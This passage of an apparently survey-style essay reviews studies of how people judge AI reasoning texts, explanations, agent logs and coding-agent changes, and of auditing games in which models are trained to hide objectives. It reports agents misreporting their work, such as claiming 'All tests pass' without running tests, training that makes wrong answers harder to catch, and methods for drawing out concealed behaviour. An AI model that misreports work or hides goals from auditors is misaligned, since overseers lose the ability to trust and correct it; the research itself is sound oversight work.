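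Readers may also understand influence differently from how the deletion test measures it. Someone who picks the price calculation is probably thinking of logic, since there would be no total to doubt without it. The deletion test identifies whatever steered the model's writing. Reviewers need the logic to tell whether the total is correct, but they need to know what steered the model to understand why it double-checked this total and not another.

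The result is therefore good evidence that people cannot tell what influenced a model just by reading its reasoning text. It is much weaker evidence on whether they can find mistakes in that text, because nobody asked them to. It also concerns influences on the next sentence, not the final answer, and it comes from easy arithmetic and two models from 2025.

### Five displays of hard exam answers

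In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian entrance examination for engineering colleges. The participants had finished secondary school, so they knew some of the science but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict.

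The experimenters assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the problem and the answer. A second also saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning text, and a third saw a summary of it by another model. A fourth group saw a one-sided explanation, in which a different model gave reasons the answer was correct. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not be.

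Palod and colleagues report how often people accepted correct answers and how often their verdicts were right overall. Hit and false-alarm rates follow from these figures. People with the full reasoning text accepted 76.0% of the correct answers, so their false-alarm rate was 24.0%. Because half the answers were wrong, overall accuracy is the average of the acceptance rate for correct answers and the hit rate:

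60.4% = (76.0% + hit rate) / 2, so the hit rate was 44.8%.

The same calculation for all five displays gives this table.

| Display | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47% | 39% | 0.2 | +0.2 | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning text | 45% | 24% | 0.6 | +0.4 | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning text | 48% | 35% | 0.3 | +0.2 | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 42% | 25% | 0.5 | +0.4 | 58.3% |
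| Two-sided explanation | 53% | 32% | 0.5 | +0.2 | 60.4% |

Sensitivity (d′) was about the same with the full reasoning text as with the two-sided explanation, but response bias (c) differed. People who read the reasoning text were more inclined to accept answers. For every 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, the two-sided explanation led people to reject about 8 more of each.

None of the displays made people good at the task, and the highest d′ was about 0.6. The differences between displays are also uncertain. With roughly 100 wrong and 100 correct answers per display, each d′ has a standard error of almost 0.2, so even the gap between the answer alone and the full reasoning text could be due to chance.

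### One-sided and two-sided explanations

Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because it alone led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the bare answer did. Yet their figures show the same pattern for the summary. People who saw it accepted 66.0% of correct answers, compared with 60.4% for the bare answer, and 51.0% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2%.

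They also define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They write in their introduction that reasoning texts and one-sided explanations raised false trust above the level for bare answers, but in their results bare answers had the highest false trust, at 47.3%. The rates for the full reasoning text (41.9%) and the two-sided explanation (40.9%) hardly differed.

The paper later divides the judgements by how well people thought they knew the problem. Among people who said they might solve it given time, the two-sided explanation did best, with 64.0% correct verdicts compared with 61.7% for the full reasoning text. Among those who could not solve it, the full reasoning text had slightly more correct verdicts than the two-sided explanation (58.9% to 56.7%) and lower false trust. People who said they knew the answer at once did best with no explanation (80.0%) and worst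 with the two-sided one (61.5%), but the last figure may come from as few as 13 judgements. This breakdown does not support a general advantage for two-sided explanations.

People accepted far more answers when they found the full reasoning text helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. When they called it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and the reported rates imply that they caught only about 16% of the wrong ones. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and caught about 78%. With the two-sided explanation, acceptance depended much less on whether people found it helpful (59.7% compared with 50.9%), and they caught about half the wrong answers either way. A two-sided explanation may therefore make people less likely to accept a wrong answer because they find the text clear. However, people rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, which weakens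 this evidence, since some may have called a text helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

The helpfulness ratings also fit the findings of Levy and colleagues. People called the one-sided explanation helpful in 83.0% of cases and the model's own reasoning text in only 56.5%. They thought an explanation written afterwards by a different model revealed the most about how the AI reached its answer.

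An example from the paper suggests why the two-sided explanation made people more cautious. The problem is an integral, and DeepSeek-R1's answer is correct. The reasons against it are a list of possible slips, such as a wrong sign that would lead to another option. None of these slips occurs in the solution, but a reader who cannot do the calculus cannot tell. A list like this gives people a reason to hesitate over any answer. It would improve their sensitivity only if the objections to wrong answers were usually stronger than the objections to correct ones.

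An organisation may still want caution, but caution causes more false alarms for each extra error caught when errors are rarer than in the experiment, where half the answers were wrong. If 100 answers in 1,000 were wrong and people behaved in the same way, they would catch 8 more errors with the two-sided explanation than with the full reasoning text, and raise about 75 more false alarms.

One-sided reasons can also sway people doing real work. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with 228 people (72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute) who screened early-stage proposals for a competition on fairer access to health care. The language model GPT-4 recommended whether each of 48 proposals should pass or fail. Some screeners had no AI help, some saw only the recommendation, and some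 also saw written reasons for it. Over 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Screeners agreed most often when the reasons were persuasive and consistent.

The screeners with AI help also performed better overall than those without it, so agreeing with the AI was often right. The harm came when the AI was wrong, meaning that it disagreed with an expert panel, since nobody yet knew which proposals would succeed. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, iStart's trade-press report on the research, describes screeners who turned down promising proposals against the panel's judgement.

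Convincing explanations do not always increase agreement. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which Martens and colleagues had a language model write short narratives from the output of SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. People found the narratives more convincing than the raw output in 93% of cases and understood the underlying model much better, but they agreed with its decisions no more often than before.

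### The format of a reasoning text

The same reasoning can appear as plain prose, as a plan followed by its execution or as a series of smaller questions. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six such formats, using texts written by GPT-5. They kept only the problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, which were 27 of 140. For nine of these, they planted a single error in some of the texts, either a miscalculation or a false premise, and recorded whether the study's 50 participants picked the exact step containing it.

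| Format | Chosen as favourite | False-alarm rate | Errors correctly located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with no reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| One of five attempts, with the level of agreement among them | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
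| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

People found the planted error far more often in plain text than in the plan-then-solve format, although plan-then-solve was the overall favourite. A visible plan may make a text feel orderly without making any single step easier to check. The plan also did little to show how the text was organised, since people noticed a change of approach in 60% of the texts with a plan and 58% of the plain ones.

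Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Lim and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, and no format scored above 0.37. Readers of a reasoning text may therefore disagree about what mattered, whether or not any of their accounts is faithful.

Preference and performance differ less than they first seem to. The plan-then-solve format beat plain text by only 13 votes to 11. People also rated plain text as the easiest to understand and the one they would rely on most, which fits how well they did with it. They thought the series of smaller questions was best for locating errors, and they located 90.5% of the planted errors in that format, so their votes were not far off. Lim and colleagues stress, however, that it also had the most false alarms.

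These rates come from small samples. The false-alarm rates for plain text and plan-then-solve correspond to about 2 and 5 false alarms in 26 correct texts each, which is no real difference. The gap in locating errors, about 21 of 22 compared with 12 of 21, is harder to attribute to chance. But the planted errors in both formats came from only six problems, so one or two that were unusually well hidden in the planned version could have produced much of the gap. The participants were volunteers recruited in classes at the researchers' own university. During the error test, each of them saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could have found a mistake by comparing versions, whereas a reviewer at work usually has only one version.

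Planted errors may also be easier to find than errors a model makes itself. The training in Wen and colleagues' study made wrong programs harder to catch, whereas the errors in Lim and colleagues' experiment had not been optimised to escape notice.

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed a reasoning format specifically for checking. Each step states its goal, premises and result, so that a reader can verify it without remembering the rest. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier steps it depends on, and a reader who finds a mistake can correct that step and have the model redo what follows. This design largely fits the theory of distributed cognition, because it moves work from the reader's memory to the screen.

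Schröppel had 80 people check four solutions to arithmetic problems, two of them wrong, in either the new format or ordinary step-by-step text. People rated the new format as significantly more useful and easier to use. They judged 62% of the solutions correctly with it and 68% with ordinary text, a difference that was not statistically significant. More worryingly, only 13 of the 37 people with the new format recognised at least one wrong solution as wrong, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. Schröppel does not test this difference, which falls just short of significance in a simple comparison (p ≈ 0.06). The study also excluded 61 people who had begun or completed it, mostly for copying text, so the two groups may have been less alike than random assignment would have made them.

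A likely drawback of the new format is its length. Steps that make sense on their own have to repeat information, and the model's output was about three times as long as ordinary reasoning. Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefits.

### Length, sources and contradictions

Length can also affect how much people trust an explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, cite psychological research in which people favoured longer and more detailed explanations. They suggest that language models give long answers partly because they are trained on feedback from people, who prefer such answers. None of the experiments above isolates the effect of length, because the reasoning texts, summaries and formats also differed in content.

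Kim and colleagues' own experiment separated the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. Each person saw eight answers from an AI, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could follow the links before giving their own answer. In the rates below, an AI answer counts as flagged if the participant gave a different one.

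| Display | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 22% | 33% | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| With explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| With sources | 32% | 27% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| With both | 23% | 20% | +0.1 | +0.8 |

A d′ below zero means people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the AI's wrong answers tended to match what participants already believed. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Sources raised sensitivity (d′) by about 0.5 and left response bias almost unchanged.

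This difference fits Blackwell's ordering, because an explanation a model writes to support its answer gives the reader little independent evidence, while a link leads to information from outside the model. When links were available, people followed one only about a quarter of the time, so the average effect probably understates how much sources help those who read them. Some participants also wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, and mostly led to accurate pages. Fake or irrelevant links could make an answer seem just as credible without giving readers a way to catch its errors.

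Adding an explanation to the sources removed much of their benefit. People caught 32% of wrong answers with sources alone and 23% with both. Explanations also reduced follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came with neither an explanation nor sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. In a real review, asking such a question might have exposed the error.

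Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs and then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. Reviewers can spot such a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject. But the researchers had not planted the contradictions, and there were only three, so the questions they appeared in may simply have been easier.

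Reviewers cannot count on contradictions to keep revealing errors. When Wen and colleagues trained a model to win the approval of judges who had little time, its arguments for wrong answers became more consistent. Training a model to write convincing explanations would probably remove contradictions faster than errors.

### Stated uncertainty and highlighted passages

Another approach is to tell reviewers where the model may be wrong by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure", showing a confidence score or highlighting doubtful passages. Kim and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with language models, some forms of this information helped people rely on answers appropriately and others did not.

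A confidence score can help people decide how far to trust a system in general without helping them find its mistakes. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. Suppose ten answers each carry a score of 90% and one of them is wrong. The scores are accurate, and a reviewer who believes them will expect one error in ten. But the scores are identical, so to raise their sensitivity on these answers, the reviewer would need other information that shows which one is wrong.

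Confidence scores are also often inaccurate. Palod and colleagues cite research in which language models, asked how confident they were, tended to overstate it, particularly on questions that needed specialist knowledge. Reviewers most need a warning on these questions because they are least able to check the answers themselves.

Highlighting uncertain passages is more specific than giving the whole answer one score, and it can direct a reviewer to a suspect name or number. But when a model is confidently wrong, its worst mistakes are not highlighted, and the highlighting elsewhere is likely to make reviewers miss them.

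### Summaries in place of reasoning texts

Most people who use leading AI products never see a full reasoning text. Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries. Such a summary may not reflect the reasoning text, which itself may not reflect what produced the answer.

The integral problem from the exam experiment illustrates the second gap. In the full text, DeepSeek-R1 works through the calculation line by line and checks several times whether a rule applies. The summary names the rule and the method, then skips to the result with the phrase "after performing the necessary calculations". A mistake in those calculations would have been visible in the full text but not in the summary. The summary also omits the repeated checks, so a reader cannot tell whether the model kept checking its work or wrote the solution straight through.

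Summaries are also likely to omit the sentences that Levy and colleagues found influential. A person or program summarising a text about James's sprints would keep the 60 metres and drop "let me break this down step by step", although deleting that phrase changed what the model wrote next. A summary organised around the logic of a solution may therefore convey the argument well but be a poor guide to what influenced the model.

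There is little experimental evidence on summaries. In the exam experiment, people's sensitivity with summaries (0.3) was between their sensitivity with the bare answer and with the full reasoning text, but the study was too small to distinguish the three. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, wrote those summaries and was told to keep them under 250 words. The companies' own summaries may be better or worse.

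Findings about full reasoning texts also may not apply to people who see only summaries. Levy and colleagues used openly available models because they could obtain and edit the complete text. A developer's safety staff may have that text for their own models, while a customer reviewing the same answer sees a shorter display with different omissions. Either group could have the higher hit rate, since the full text contains more clues but takes longer to read.

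## User studies of people checking AI agents' work

People who check an AI agent's work have to judge its actions as well as its answer. Like readers of reasoning texts, they can work from a full record or something shorter. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington compared several such displays in three studies. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

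The study used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its standard display lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots and a live view of the browser. The answer appears at the end.

### The aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned to visit four times in a year.

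Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants in those attempts noticed the estimate, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

The answer to this task is a single sum of money, and a reader can't tell from the sum whether it is based on a guess. If the agent's guess for a child's day ticket is $5 too high, the saving comes out $20 too high, because the five-year-old goes four times.

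The agent also had to make choices that the question left open. The aquarium charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents have their own prices. Two participants noticed the assumption, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

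Some participants saw the problem but could not fix it, so the ten wrong answers out of 12 cannot be read as a miss rate. The researchers had also picked tasks likely to cause trouble. On an easier task, ordering a pizza, only one of nine completed attempts went wrong. There, the log showed three items added to the cart when the browser had added two, and the participant read the log and believed it.

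### A flowchart, a linked text and a checklist

Nine of the 12 participants found the standard display too long or repetitive, so for the second study the researchers designed three shorter ones. They made them by hand from the agent's logs:

- The *flowchart* shows the main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order.
- The *linked text* justifies the answer in a few sentences. Clicking on an underlined phrase opens a screenshot with the evidence highlighted.
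- The *checklist* lists the requirements that a correct result must meet, with a tick beside each one the agent met. Below them it lists the agent's assumptions, for example that the family will not bring guests.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the results of finished tasks were correct. They could always open the full log. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

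| Display | Wrong results recognised | Correct results recognised | Average time | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 s | 2.75 |
| Linked text | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 s | 2.17 |
| Checklist | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 s | 2.08 |

Participants made the most correct judgements with the checklist, but also took the longest. They made only six more correct judgements with it than with the flowchart, and each display had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain the difference. For example, one wrong result shown with the checklist was that no gym within 200 metres of a Manhattan park offers early classes, which many people would doubt without any help. One shown with the flowchart was a link to the wrong version of the dog genome, which few people could judge at sight. Participants could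 also answer that they had too little information. The researchers counted this as correct for both wrong results shown with the linked text, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

### Why a sensible process persuades people

Six participants justified accepting a wrong result by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that its steps "seem logical".

A flowchart of the aquarium task would show the agent looking up day tickets and annual passes, multiplying by four and subtracting. Most people would do the same, so they would approve of the process. The error is inside one box, which looks the same whether the agent found the child's price or invented it. The flowchart makes the plan easy to judge, but a good plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. The apartment buyers who saw a pricing model's workings had a similar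 problem, since they could follow the calculation and still overlook the unusual number of bathrooms.

Other participants accepted wrong results because the display showed evidence for every criterion they could think of. Some had not opened all the screenshots.

Removing the process caused different problems, because people sometimes need it to find an error. One participant, asked about hikes that parents had recommended, found an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the people who wrote the reviews had children. Another problem was lost context, which one participant complained was "very torn apart" in the checklist. Participants went back to the full log eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the linked text.

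The order of the steps matters because an error in one carries into those that depend on it. If the child's price is a guess, the cost of four visits and the saving are unreliable too. Someone reading the steps in order can see this. A checklist lists the price, the cost and the saving as separate items, so the last two can be ticked because their arithmetic is right.

### Faster, more confident and no better at catching errors

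For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full log. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant lines and screenshots. Requirements had a green tick if the agent had met them, a red cross if the evidence contradicted them and a yellow question mark if the agent had not found out whether they were met. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this display and four with the standard one. Half the results were wrong. They had about five minutes per result and could search the web themselves.

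The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, as Vaccaro and colleagues did. The full formula also shrinks the result slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate differences:

g = (average with new display − average with standard display) / s × [1 − 3/(4k − 1)],

where s is the standard deviation and k is the number of observations minus the number of groups. When participants correctly identified a wrong result, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the standard one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, and there were 26 such judgements, so k is 24. The difference of −41 seconds is −0.67 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to −0.65.

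| | Standard display | New display | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, but the intervals here are too wide for these labels to mean much. The gain in speed could be large or zero, and the effect on accuracy could be anything from a moderate loss to a large improvement. An experiment with two separate groups would need almost 500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18. If everyone used both displays, it would need fewer people, but still far more than 12. The intervals for time and confidence may even be too narrow, because the same person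 can contribute several of the judgements they are based on. In addition, all the missed errors came from only four wrong results.

The published averages are possible only if participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results (54%) with each display. The new display's small gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from fewer false alarms. Participants raised none with it and two with the standard display.

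Reviewers' confidence also became a less useful sign of errors with the new display. With the standard display, they were less confident when they accepted a wrong result (3.6) than when they accepted a correct one (5.0), so a hesitant approval was a reason to check again. With the new display, the ratings were nearly equal, at 4.8 and 4.7. The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers copied them from the agent's own log, so a requirement got a tick whenever the log recorded it as met, even if the agent had not met it.

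Studies of this size can show that competent people miss certain errors, and they can uncover reasons that nobody had thought to test, but they cannot show which display will help reviewers catch more errors.

### What an action log leaves out

An action log records everything the agent did, so it doesn't show the searches the agent never made. Reviewers can check the entries against the web pages, but to notice a gap they need their own idea of what the log should contain. Every participant in the third study felt that the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task, and one said they could only check individual facts.

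In the first study, for example, participants asked the agent for all the tuna appetisers on a cooking website. In most failed attempts, the agent did not scroll down to the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible. A list of the recipes it did find looks complete to anyone who has not seen that section.

Sources that the agent did not consult are just as hard to see. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Links to evidence don't reveal these sources, because they lead only to the pages the agent chose. One participant objected that such links make the reader check the answer by following the agent's own path.

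The agent's choices can also leave no trace. On the aquarium's website, visitors have to tick a box to get the prices for Washington residents. The agent consistently left the box unticked, which does not produce a line in a log, and so treated the family as non-residents. The Seattle Children's Museum shows all its prices on one page of its website, and there the agent consistently treated the family as residents. The layout of the page seems to have determined which prices the agent used.

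A list of assumptions can reveal such choices, and participants praised it for that. One participant preferred the checklist because only it showed what the agent could not find. However, a person or program has to write the list. A program using the log could add the residence question only if it also had outside information that residents pay a different price.

Many people skip the log and rely on the agent's summary of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with the logs of 5,115 real sessions with coding agents. On average, a summary referred to 9% of the logged actions. The figure is low mainly because the summaries are short. The median summary made four claims about a session of 59 actions, and each claim could count towards only one action, so even if all four matched different actions, the summary would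 have covered only 7% of the session.

The individual cases are more worrying. In one, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files for certain words without running a test. When an agent departed from its original plan, its messages also tended to resemble the plan more than its actions. This is partly due to how the researchers defined resemblance, since a message that matches a plan the agent carried out will also match the log of its actions. But a reviewer who asks only whether the process sounds sensible may be judging one that didn't happen.

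People can still miss things when they watch an agent live. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who supervised web agents on pages with manipulative designs, such as unfavourable terms hidden in small print. The display showed the agent's written plan beside the browser. Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed actions. People also became less aware of the manipulative designs. Supervision still helped somewhat, because people often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected.

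### Code that passes its checks

Software is better suited to experiments, because researchers can plant a defect and test whether the reviewer removed it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent for six short Python tasks. Automatic checks ran on the agent's code, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the checks fail and a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a hidden defect but passed the checks.

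Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of these 71 failures, people did more than run the required checks, but what they did often could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the faulty code gives $50.

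Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Any check beyond the required ones | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect in another way. In about half the cases, people never had the decisive evidence in front of them, and in five they had it but misread it. The checks had accurately reported a pass, but people took this to mean more than it did.

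Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect as on tasks where they did not (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into the repair. They also did better straight after a visible failure, fixing 12 of 24 hidden defects, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, so this is only weak evidence that a failure makes people alert for a short time.

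The defects varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed the billing defect 75% of the time and another only 8% of the time, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to how often people fix defects in code generally.

### The size of a change and the order of its files

Professional programmers usually review a *change*, a set of edits to one or more files. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people to accept or reject a proposed edit. People accepted wrong edits more often when the code was more complex. Whether the edit was labeled as written by a human or an AI made no statistically detectable difference.

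That contrasts with what reviewers say about themselves. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% reported that they demand more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Reviewers may be more careful at work, where they have to keep working with the code, than in an experiment. They may also overestimate their own caution.

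Complexity is not the same as size, and the best evidence on size and file order comes from research that was not specifically about AI-written code. Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, planted two bugs in a change of five files, one in the first file and one in the last, and swapped the two files for some participants. Each bug therefore appeared in both positions. The 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last, according to Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*

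*Does Order Matter?* looks for the same effect in 330,343 past changes to 182 software projects. Review tools usually list files alphabetically. Of the files listed first, 56.7% later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. The gap is small and hard to interpret, because only very large changes have a thirtieth file. Changes of about ten files had the lowest rate of later fixes.

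Reviewers paid less attention to each file as changes grew. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file would receive any comment by about 8.7%, so the odds in a ten-file change were roughly half those in a two-file change. An agent that edits many files at once would spread its reviewer's attention in the same way. However, files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix later, perhaps because difficult files get more comments and also have more bugs.

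### AI-written descriptions and reviews

Coding agents usually describe their own changes for the reviewer. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to well-structured descriptions, although simpler changes may also be easier to describe well. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), 1.7% of the descriptions were badly inconsistent with the code, and some inconsistent descriptions claimed changes that the agent had not made. Changes with badly inconsistent descriptions took 3.5 times as long to be accepted into the project. Neither study determined how many defects reviewers missed.

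Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, counted defects and gave some reviewers a ready-made review, which goes further than a description. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. Some reviewers started without a review, some with one by the language model GPT-4, and some with a list of every planted problem, which they believed an AI had written.

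Reviewers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 raised. With its help they found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time because they had to check each comment against the code. They also concentrated on the places the review mentioned and searched less elsewhere. This happened even with a review that listed every defect, so a better model would not necessarily remove the effect. Although the effect is harmless when the list is complete, reviewers given an incomplete list are less likely to look where the remaining defects are.

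AI reviews have since become routine. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% of 2,590 respondents had used AI for reviewing, and 93% had seen comments from an AI review program on changes they were reviewing. Extra AI output can give reviewers more to check. In a randomised trial in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers at a company who were shown AI-written corrections based on their own comments spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the corrections too. The tool's developers then collapsed the corrections in the reviewer's view, so reviewers saw them only if they chose to.

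## Audits of models with a planted fault

In an *auditing game*, one team plants a fault in a language model, called the *target*, by training it to have a hidden behaviour, such as favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. Investigators who don't know what the behaviour is or how the model was trained then try to identify it. Because the first team knows the answer, it can test a tool by checking whether investigators with the tool identify the behaviour more often than those without it. A tool can pass a randomisation test and have accurate labels but still fail this test if it doesn't help investigators find the fault.

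### A hidden objective and four teams

Several later studies build on a game that Marks and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, and to keep this objective secret. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams found the objective.

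The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into labeled features. An investigator runs ordinary prompts through the target, lists the features that activate and looks for any that seem out of place. If a question about dinner activates a feature for pleasing a grader, the investigator has something to follow up. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the hidden objective by inspecting active features. The teams also used other techniques, so the result does not show that they needed this one.

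Asking the target directly was less promising because Marks and colleagues had trained it not to reveal its objective. To get around this training, they introduced a method in which the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can work because a model may have learned to hide something only when it answers as the assistant.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Four teams are also too few to compare tools. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described a replay with AI agents as investigators. One agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing it. Interpretability tools and a program that searched the training data by meaning were both key to winning.

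A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so much of the gain may have come from trying more often. The researchers had also used this auditing game while developing the agents, so the results may be better than they would be on a new target.

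### Fifty-six targets and 13 sets of tools

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the situation, such as "contextual optimism", where the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. The team instilled each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess it in two ways, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models to audit.

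An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the target, and all but one set included an extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and another model counted the investigation as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour.

Three of the tools change how the investigator questions the target. With *text completion*, the target continues raw text. With *user sampling*, it writes the user's message. With *prefilling*, the investigator writes the first words of the target's reply. Each tool also comes in a *scaffolded* version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the results together.

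| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolded questioning did best overall, although it uses no information about the target's internal activity. The two most helpful tools that do use this information were *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and a form of steering based on prompts that draw out confessions. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target.

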